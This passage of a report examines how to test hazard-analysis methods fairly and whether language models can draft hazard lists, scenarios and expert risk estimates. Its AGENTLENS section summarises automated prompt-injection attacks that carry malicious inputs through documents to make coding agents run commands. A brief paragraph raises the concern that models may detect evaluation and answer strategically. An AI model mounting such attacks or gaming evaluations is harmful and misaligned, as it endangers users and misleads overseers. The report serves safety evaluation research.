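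The NRC exercises also had no group without STPA. Thomas and colleagues point out that professional teams using standard techniques had overlooked these flaws, but the flaws were included because those teams had overlooked them, so this is not a fair comparison. Suppose STPA and an older method each find half of all flaws, independently of each other. Among the flaws the older method missed, STPA will find about half, while the older method scores 0% by definition. A new team using the older method might also find about half, but no such team was tested. The same objection applies to the cooling pump test, because the pump's designers had also missed its flaw.

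### Building a fairer test

Thomas told the NRC in 2018 that a proper test needs engineers who do not know what the problem is. That is right, but the test also has to show what the engineers would have found without the method, and keep the examiner from judging their findings too generously.

A researcher can test a method on real flaws that the participants have not heard of, or on planted ones. For example, the email assistant's design requires a person to approve every message to a new address, and the researcher could add "unless the message is a reply". A fraudster who writes first would then receive the contracts without anybody's approval. The researcher knows where the planted flaws are and can include as many as the test needs. Participants can't have read about them in the news, though they may know similar ones.

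The description must not give the flaw away. In *LLM-Assisted Generation of Transparent, Open-Source Multiphysics Models of Electrochemical Devices* (2026), researchers planted errors in the instructions for a computer model without telling the AI agent building it. Where nearby text named the affected quantity, they changed that text too, so the agent could not find the error just by noticing a contradiction. Similarly, if another page of the assistant's design still said that all new addresses need approval, careful proofreading would be enough to find the exception.

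The researcher then assigns teams at random to four groups. The percentages are illustrations of how many teams report a flaw:

| | Ordinary discussion | STPA |
|---|---|---|
| Not told about the flaw | 20% | 44% |
| Told about the flaw | 80% | 86% |

The method's benefit is the 24-point difference in the first row. Both groups need the same documents, time and access to experts, or the difference won't measure that benefit. If the STPA group spends three hours learning the method, the other group should have three more hours to study the system.

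The group that knows about the flaw but doesn't use the method shows how often people write down a flaw simply because they know about it. Without this group, the researcher would have to guess that rate. The group also provides a check on the test itself: if only 30% of the teams that know about the flaw receive credit for it, either the scoring is too strict or people are leaving out what they know.

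The researcher therefore needs to record participants' knowledge before the test, because people misremember what they knew once they have learned the answer. The researcher can ask each person to write down the incidents and weaknesses they know of in similar systems, since asking directly about the approval rule would reveal the flaw. After the test, the researcher can compare these notes with the flaws and analyse separately any team whose prior knowledge gave it an advantage.

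A fair test also uses the same flaws for all the groups being compared, since some flaws are harder to find than others. *The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review* (2026) describes an experiment in which each of 47 design documents with planted defects went through all four kinds of review, so the researchers could see which defects each kind caught. People remember a document they have already reviewed, so a workshop experiment needs different teams for each condition.

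### Deciding what counts as a find

Geddes had no written rule for recognising the cause of the pump failure. In the electrochemical study, an error counted as detected only if the agent called it a defect in its log, named the affected relation and proposed a correction. A similar rule for the assistant might count an entry only if the person wrote that a file can leave the company without approval and gave replies as the reason, so "Approval might fail" would not qualify. A rule this strict rejects some vague entries from people who were close to the right answer, but it does so for every group, provided the researcher writes the rule before reading any results.

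A team can also reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. A reviewer may reject the assistant's design because the spam filter is weak, but never notice the exception for replies. *From Prose to Properties* (2026), which tested automated checks of research claims, therefore reports correct verdicts and detected faults separately. On the cases that two AI judges both completed, the one with a calculator detected slightly more faults than the other (318 against 307, out of 484) but gave fewer correct verdicts (383 against 415).

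The judges should not know which group wrote an entry. STPA terms such as "unsafe control action" reveal the method, so someone who is not scoring can rewrite all entries as plain sentences. A second person can check that the rewriting has not made vague entries more precise.

A long list of general worries will match some flaws by luck. Testers can estimate how often this happens by using decoys, which are plausible flaws that the system does not have. One way to get decoys is to write two versions of the design with ten different flaws in each, so that the flaws in one version are decoys for the other. Each team studies one version, and the judges compare its list with all 20 flaws without knowing which version the team had. If teams match 50% of the flaws in their own version and 20% of those in the other, about a fifth of the flaws would have matched by luck. The corrected detection rate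 is (0.50 − 0.20) ÷ (1 − 0.20), or about 38%.

Researchers can test the judges with fabricated findings. *We Fixed the Scorer First* gave its scorer 12 fabricated claims and 12 real ones. The scorer rejected all of the fabricated claims and kept 11 of the real ones. This is a good result, but the check was small. By the formula above, a scorer that accepts about a fifth of fabricated claims could still reject all 12.

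### Planted errors for people who approve AI systems

In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) propose using planted errors to test whether the people who decide to deploy an AI system understand its safety case, the documented argument that the system is safe enough. Their example is a fictional robotics company considering an AI agent to write code for robots that work alongside people.

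Barrett and colleagues have designed, but not yet run, tests in which an expert plants errors for a decision-maker to find. In one test, the expert plants an error in the safety case. In another, the expert plants two or three substantial errors in an analysis of the system and its surroundings, and the decision-maker does not know how many there are. To pass, the decision-maker must find and explain all of them, but well-argued false alarms are acceptable.

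Hiding the number of errors is sensible because a decision-maker who knows there are three will stop after the third. But passing requires finding every error, so the result depends heavily on how many the expert planted. A decision-maker who has an independent 70% chance of finding each error would pass 49% of the time with two errors and only 34% of the time with three. Reporting the share of errors found would be fairer than pass or fail. Decision-makers also know that they are looking for planted errors, so they will probably read more suspiciously than they would on a busy day before a release.

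Barrett and colleagues suggest that the expert who planted the errors should also judge the answers, though they put a question mark after this suggestion for the second test. Their doubt is justified, because that expert is in the same position as Geddes. It would be better to have a second expert judge the answers using a written rule. Allowing false alarms is also risky without decoys, because a decision-maker could pass by objecting to nearly everything.

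In another of the proposal's tests, the decision-maker has 90 minutes, without AI assistance, to go through the system with guide words similar to HAZOP's and raise objections that the safety case has not recorded. An expert must judge at least two of them new and credible. This could reveal real weaknesses that nobody planted, but it gives no detection rate, because nobody knows how many such weaknesses there are.

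The proposal tests people, but a researcher could adapt it to test a method by training half of the decision-makers in STPA and giving the other half the same amount of time with the documents.

### Planted flaws may be too easy

The main objection to planted flaws is that real ones are harder to find. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) measured the difference for a program that checks a language model's answers to database questions and withholds those that seem unreliable. The researchers planted 480 errors, 60 of each of eight kinds. Four mechanical checks caught every error of the kind they were designed for, and the checks that relied on judgement withheld 70–90% of theirs. The program withheld only 43.7% of the wrong answers that the model had produced by itself.

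It also withheld between a third and two-fifths of the correct answers that the researchers had left unchanged as controls. It therefore stopped real errors only a little more often than it stopped correct answers, and the results for planted errors alone would not have shown this.

The planted errors all came from the checklist the program used, which probably explains much of the gap. The same could easily happen in a test of STPA. A researcher who knows the method will tend to plant commands that are missing, late or wrong, and STPA's table has a column for each of these. The test would be fairer if someone who doesn't know which methods are being tested wrote the flaws. That person could also adapt flaws from accidents in other industries, such as a protective function that overrides a genuine emergency command.

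Researchers can also use documents with their original flaws, as a separate part of the Elephant-Goldfish experiment did. These flaws are realistic, but the researcher may not know all of them, so the answer key may again be incomplete. Planted flaws are better for comparing two methods under equal conditions, though natural flaws better show whether the advantage would hold in practice.

### The cost, and what a small team can do

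A researcher would need about 58 teams per group, each looking for one flaw, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 20% and 44% at the usual 5% significance level. Planting ten flaws per design reduces the number of teams needed, but by less than a factor of ten, because a team that finds one flaw is more likely to find others. If the correlation between a team's results on any two flaws is 0.2, ten flaws provide only as much information as 10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.2), or about 3.6, independent ones, so the researcher would need about 17 teams per group. With four people per team working one day each, the two uninformed groups alone would take 136 person-days, not counting training, writing the flaws and judging.

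A single company probably won't pay for this just to choose a workshop method, but a regulator or an industry association might, since the result would be useful to many companies.

A team of seven can still learn something in an afternoon. One person plants three flaws in a copy of a design document, writes down what will count as finding each one, and stays out of the workshop. The copy needs a clear label so that nobody later builds from it. The other six first list hazards without any method, then split into two groups of three. One group uses STPA and the other continues as before. A colleague who does not know which group wrote which list scores them. Since both groups have the same extra time, a flaw that only the STPA group finds after the split is at least a hint that the method helped.

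Such a test can't prove that a method works when there are only three flaws to find. Even if a team found all three, the lower bound on the method's detection rate would be 37%, and one team's three results are not really independent. The test is better at exposing an exaggerated claim. If a method revealed 95% of flaws like these, independently of one another, a team would miss two or more of the three less than 1% of the time.

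Several companies could also use the same rules and combine their results. Twenty such afternoons would produce 60 attempts with STPA and 60 without it. The companies would have to agree beforehand to report the results of every afternoon, including those in which the method revealed nothing.

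## Can language models replace the experts?

Even a small test of a workshop method takes seven people an afternoon, and a full panel to estimate probabilities can take months. A language model produces answers in minutes, so companies have a reason to try one. Whether it can replace experts may depend on whether the task is to list hazards, write scenarios or estimate probabilities.

### Drafting hazard lists

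In an early attempt, Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023, *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*) had ChatGPT apply STPA to a car's automatic emergency brake and to a system that adjusts customers' electricity use. When they asked for the whole analysis at once, ChatGPT missed some of the unsafe control actions that human analysts had found, though it also found some new ones. When they asked for one step at a time, it found everything the analysts had, plus some new ones. It did best when experts checked each answer and asked follow-up questions.

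Qi and colleagues concluded that ChatGPT was inadequate alone but that ChatGPT and human experts together might outperform experts alone. The second conclusion is weak because the human lists used for comparison came from published papers, which ChatGPT may have seen in training. The experts who checked ChatGPT's answers also put in extra work, and the same effort might have lengthened a purely human list.

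The wording of the prompt also mattered. A prompt that spelled out the parts of an unsafe control action raised the share of correct entries by 9 percentage points over a plain question, but produced 1.5 fewer correct entries per command than a general prompt telling ChatGPT to act as a safety expert. A company that wants high recall might therefore do better with the general prompt and more checking.

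*SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine much newer models on 1,000 of 3,000 cases from real hazard workshops in the car industry. All 3,000 concern the same malfunction, in which a car produces drive force that it should not. The models received three solved examples and a description of the situation, including the speed, road, weather and other people nearby. They had to describe what could happen and who was at risk, then rate the danger.

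A separate language model graded the descriptions against the engineers' own, on a scale from 0 to 1, and its grades correlated well with those of certified engineers. Most of the nine models scored above 0.9 for naming the people at risk, but none scored above 0.2 for describing the chain of events that leads to the danger. Wu and colleagues say that the models often produce "plausible hazard narratives", but a plausible description can still leave out what makes the situation dangerous.

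The models also rated the danger poorly. The industry's standard assigns a safety class by rating how severe the harm would be, how often the situation arises, and how well people could control it. The best model scored 0.261 out of 1 on a measure that gives rare classes as much weight as common ones. The most worrying mistake is to decide that a dangerous case needs no special safety measures, which the models did in 14.9% of such cases, and in 41.0% when prompted to reason step by step.

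These low marks don't prove the models are worse than people. Two engineers agreed on about 90% of the reference answers, but they were reviewing existing answers, which is easier than rating a case from scratch. A fresh team might have disagreed more, as the two hospital teams did over their FMEA scores. The newest OpenAI model in the test was GPT-5.5, so later models may score higher. The test also supplied the dangerous situation, whereas workshop participants have to think of it themselves.

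*From “ChatGPT, list hazards” to reliable hazard identification*, an undated summary of a project on manufacturing, comes closer to comparing a model with a workshop. Engineers check the model's description of the system before the model proposes hazards, and it can look things up in safety documents. This produced a better list of hazards than simply asking the model and took less of the experts' time than a workshop, but the list was less complete than one from experts alone. The comparison covers one limited example and an unnamed model.

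Software can at least keep a model from skipping part of the table. Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, built a tool that pairs every command with each of the four ways STPA says a command can be unsafe, and creates a slot for each pair. The model must fill each slot or explain why it doesn't apply. Like a human team, a model can still fill the whole table without identifying the right circumstances.

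Models from five suppliers produced between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system. An early version of the tool found no overlap between the models' lists because the models had given the same controllers different names. Comparing the lists by meaning instead of by shared words raised the measured overlap by 43 to 61 percentage points. A figure for agreement between models is therefore of little use without the matching rule. Tetteh and colleagues also warn that models can make errors a human analyst would be less likely to make, such as citing a safety standard that does not exist.

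A model's draft is probably most useful after participants have written their own lists, because gaps in a long, fluent draft may be especially hard to notice.

### Writing scenarios

A model can also write an account of how an accident happens. *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (Mascia, Pietrantuono and colleagues, 2026) describes HaGen, a system built on incident reports that pilots, air traffic controllers and others send to NASA. An analyst chooses an outcome, such as a declared emergency. HaGen then lists contributing factors, such as icing and a failed flight computer, and writes a narrative that connects them.

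HaGen ties each scenario to evidence in two ways. It links the scenario to the most similar reports in a set the researchers had set aside, so the analyst can read about a real case. The link shows that something similar has happened, but the model did not derive the scenario from that report. HaGen also scores each scenario's plausibility based on whether each combination of causes has occurred with the same outcome before.

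Suppose icing and a failed flight computer have each preceded an emergency landing, but never together. Each cause alone has a precedent (2 out of 2) and the pair has none (0 out of 1), so the score is 2/2 + 0/1 = 1. The maximum is 2 for two causes and 3 for three, so scores can be compared only between scenarios with the same number of causes. The paper equates this sum with the share of all combinations that have a precedent, but that share is 2 out of 3 here. Neither number is the probability of an accident, because a single precedent counts as much as a hundred.

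Mascia and colleagues first checked whether each scenario was valid, meaning that it had the right format, used permitted values and ended in the requested outcome. The configuration they judged best failed this check 13% of the time. They eliminated the invalid lists of causes in a second version, where a search program chose the causes and the model wrote only the narrative.

They then measured realism by comparing each scenario with the closest of 1,993 real reports. The distance between two lists of causes ran from 0 (identical) to 1 (nothing in common). HaGen averaged 0.54, which is close to the distance between two lists of ten causes that share six (1 − 6/14 = 0.57), so a typical scenario only partly resembled a real incident. HaGen did better than random lists and about as well as older programs that cannot write a narrative.

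This scoring method favours familiar accidents. A copy of an old report would get a perfect score, while a new kind of accident, which workshop organisers would most like to hear about, would get a poor one. Mascia and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that expert ratings could help. They also used only small models from 2024, so newer ones may do much better.

Attack scenarios allow a better test, because somebody can try them. *AGENTLENS* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this for AI agents that write software. It first maps an agent's parts, known weaknesses and defences, and looks for routes from something an outsider can influence, such as a document the agent reads, to a dangerous operation, such as running a command. A language model then writes a malicious input for each route and a conversation of up to five turns to deliver it, and the system runs the attack.

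Lv and colleagues found 70 routes and confirmed 44 vulnerabilities across five widely used agents, taking an average of 40 minutes per agent. Security experts reviewed the findings, and 12 of the vulnerabilities now have entries in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. This is much stronger evidence than resemblance to old reports, because the attacks worked. Nobody knows how many vulnerabilities the system missed.

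### Standing in for a panel

SaferAI's cyber risk project needed thousands of estimates, far more than its nine human experts could provide. Murray and colleagues therefore gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 five "personas", written descriptions of security experts with different backgrounds, and compared its answers on ransomware with the human panel's. For probabilities, the simulated experts were within 6% of the human experts on average and never more than 15% away. For quantities, such as the number of criminal groups, their estimates were often lower, by up to 70%. Because of these gaps, the human panel's overall estimate of the increase in risk could be more than ten times as large as the simulated experts'.

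The simulated experts' estimates were also inconsistent. The prompt specified that the criminals' AI could solve every puzzle up to a certain difficulty, so raising that limit should never have lowered an estimate, but sometimes it did. The estimated ranges were often narrower than the starting ranges, which lowered the average for quantities with a few very high possible values. This partly explains why AI reduces the criminals' yearly damage in the models for two of the nine attacks. Murray and colleagues warn that the simulated totals may be too low in general.

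That comparison had no correct answers to check against. Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, tested panels against known scores by asking them to predict how AI agents performed on three sets of hacking tasks. Each panel consisted of one model with five personas. For each prediction, the researchers hid one score and showed the panel the others, with descriptions of the agents. The table gives the average error in percentage points for the two leading models, and for simply guessing the average of the other agents' scores.

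| Set of tasks | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Simple guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| BountyBench | 5.7 | 6.1 | 12.3 |
| Cybench | 4.5 | 4.9 | 20.0 |
| CyberGym | 5.6 | 4.9 | 16.7 |

These two models' predictions correlated with the real scores at 0.91 to 0.98. Two of the three open models in the study, GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5, did about as well, while Llama-4 Maverick was clearly worse on Cybench.

The result is good, but predicting a score was easier than estimating a risk. A simulated expert could reason that an agent was weaker than one that had scored 38% and stronger than one that had scored 22.5%, and answer 30%. There are no comparable known success rates for criminals with slightly better and slightly worse AI. The test therefore has the same weakness as seed questions in Cooke's method, since skill at it may not carry over to estimating risks. On CyberGym, the largest error came where the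 hidden agent was better than all the others, so the panel had to extrapolate. The panels were also overconfident, as the true score fell within their plausible ranges in only 39–80% of cases.

Lorenz and Fritz also asked simulated panels the ransomware questions. The table shows the median estimates for an AI that can solve the hardest puzzle.

| Source of the estimate | Criminal groups | Attempts per group per year |
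|---|---|---|
| Starting figures, without AI | 10 | 200 |
| Human experts | 30 | 400 |
| GPT-5.1 panel | 27 | 310 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 panel | 175 | 900 |

Multiplying the two columns gives 12,000 attempts a year for the human experts, about 8,400 for GPT-5.1 and 157,500 for Claude Opus 4.1. A company that used Opus 4.1 would therefore expect about 13 times as many attempts as the human panel did, before accounting for how many would succeed. In Murray and colleagues' comparison, Sonnet 4.5 erred in the other direction.

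Another disagreement came from an ambiguous question. The worksheet said that 30% of victims paid a ransom and that those who paid gave $550,000 on average. The human experts based their estimates on $550,000, but four of the five simulated experts in each panel started from 30% of that, or $165,000. After seeing a summary of the group's answers, the one Opus expert that had started from $550,000 cut its estimate from $575,000 to $275,000 because that estimate was an outlier. When Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, every simulated expert started within 6% of $550,000.

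They could find and fix this because the exercise was quick and cheap to repeat. The GPT-5.1 panel's version of the ransomware study cost about $11 and took 11 minutes, while the human version took weeks or months. Even if a model's estimates are poor, an organiser could test a questionnaire on it and correct unclear questions before sending it to the experts.

### What agreement with people can show

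Lorenz and Fritz also repeated SaferAI's malware pilot, which had used two groups of human experts. GPT-5.1's estimates were within 5 percentage points of group A's on average, while the two human groups were almost 17 points apart. The model's agreement with group A is a success only if group A was right. For example, a model that answered 72% for the hardest puzzle would agree closely with group A, but it would be 34 points too high if group B's estimate of 38% was correct.

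A language model that agreed with every expert could still be badly wrong, because models learn from what experts have written. If published reports exaggerate a danger, the experts and the model may both repeat the exaggeration. For example, the virologists' forecasts about novices in the laboratory were wrong, and a model that matched them would have been just as wrong.

Agreement still has some value. If a model's answers differed wildly from those of every competent person, the difference would need a good explanation, and comparing reasons can expose a misunderstanding, as it did with the ransom. But to find out whether a simulated panel is accurate, a company has to ask it questions whose answers can be checked, preferably questions that resemble the real ones.

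### Ten copies of one model

Ten copies of a model have the same training, even if one is prompted to act as a malware specialist and another as a compliance officer, so they lack the variety that ten human experts get from having had different careers and made different mistakes.

Suppose a model's estimates for one step of an attack are 10 percentage points too high on average, and individual answers typically vary by 3 points around that average. Averaging ten answers reduces the variation to about 1 point (3 ÷ √10), which makes the panel look more certain, but the estimate is still 10 points too high.

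Lorenz and Fritz found that changing the persona affected the estimates less than changing the model. On the ransomware questions, different personas on the same model differed by 2.4 points in the first round, while the same persona on two different models differed by 4.8. After the panels had seen a summary of their own answers, the difference between personas shrank to 0.5 points, but the difference between models shrank only to 4.4. The final spread within a panel is therefore a poor measure of the estimate's uncertainty, and Lorenz and Fritz recommend looking at the first round and at disagreement between models instead.

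Hazard lists have the same problem. Two runs of one model may produce almost the same list, and the capture-recapture formula would then give a very low estimate of the number of missing hazards. Models from different suppliers are a better choice, but they are trained on much of the same text.

Jackson and colleagues also raise a concern about circularity, because the tool estimating AI risk is itself a similar kind of AI. They suggest that more capable models may detect that they are being evaluated and could give biased or even strategic answers. Human experts can have interests too, but a company can ask them to declare those.

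### When the training data contains the answer

Prior knowledge of a vulnerability spoils a test of an elicitation method, whether a human participant has read about it or a model has the report in its training data. Such knowledge is harder to screen for in a model, because its answers about what it has read aren't reliable.

Lv and colleagues ran into this problem when they wanted to measure recall. There was no answer key for their five agents, so they used 20 publicly reported vulnerabilities in another agent, OpenClaw. Their system found 15 of the 20, with no false alarms. They acknowledge that the underlying model, Claude Opus 4.6, may have encountered these vulnerabilities in training. To check, they ran the model three times without the rest of their system, and it found 0, 2 and 2 of the 20.

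If the model would report 10% of the flaws from memory, then by the formula for an informed test, a score of 75% means that the system leads to a flaw in (0.75 − 0.10) ÷ (1 − 0.10), or 72%, of cases. But a model may remember more when given hints, just as a person may recognise a name they could not recall. The full system directs the model to particular parts of the code, which could prompt it to report a flaw that it did not report after a general request. If the model could supply half of the flaws from memory with such hints, the figure would fall to (0.75 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50), or 50%.

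In a similar check, Lorenz and Fritz asked the models for the Cybench scores without showing them any others. The average error was 18.9 points for GPT-5.1 and 13.4 for Opus 4.1, about three to four times as large as in the main test. Simple recall therefore can't explain the good predictions, though memory may still have helped.

A stronger remedy is to use only facts that became public after the model's training data ends. Lorenz and Fritz did this for Cybench, with 11 agents for GPT-5.1 and 8 for Opus 4.1. The errors rose slightly, from 4.5 to 5.3 points for GPT-5.1 and from 4.9 to 6.7 for Opus 4.1, which could be chance. A test on vulnerabilities needs newer flaws for each new model. The examiner also needs the date each flaw was first discussed publicly, which may be earlier than its official entry, and has to turn off the model's internet access. The version of OpenClaw in Lv and colleagues'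 test appears to date from March 2026, so comparing each report's date with the end of the model's training data might settle much of the doubt.

Researchers can also use systems that nobody has written about. The 44 vulnerabilities in the five agents come close to this, because the agents were public but the researchers excluded existing reports on those versions from the search. A company could also write a design with planted flaws for the test and keep it offline. Such a test loses its value once someone publishes it. The car industry cases that Wu and colleagues used came from company projects, but anyone can now download them, so future models may train on them.

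The third remedy is to alter the details of a known case. Changing only the names is not enough, because a model may recognise the case from its other details. Names can also carry information that an analyst should use. When Lorenz and Fritz hid the names and descriptions of the agents and tasks, the correlation on Cybench fell from 0.97 to −0.22. The hidden details may have helped the models recall scores, or may only have indicated which agents were better.

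A more revealing test is to change the design so that the remembered answer becomes wrong. For example, public documents now describe the nuclear cooling pump that shut itself off. An examiner could remove the protective shutdown from the description, plant a different flaw, and give a model the original design in some runs and the altered one in others. If the model reports the old shutdown equally often for both designs, it is not analysing the design it was given.
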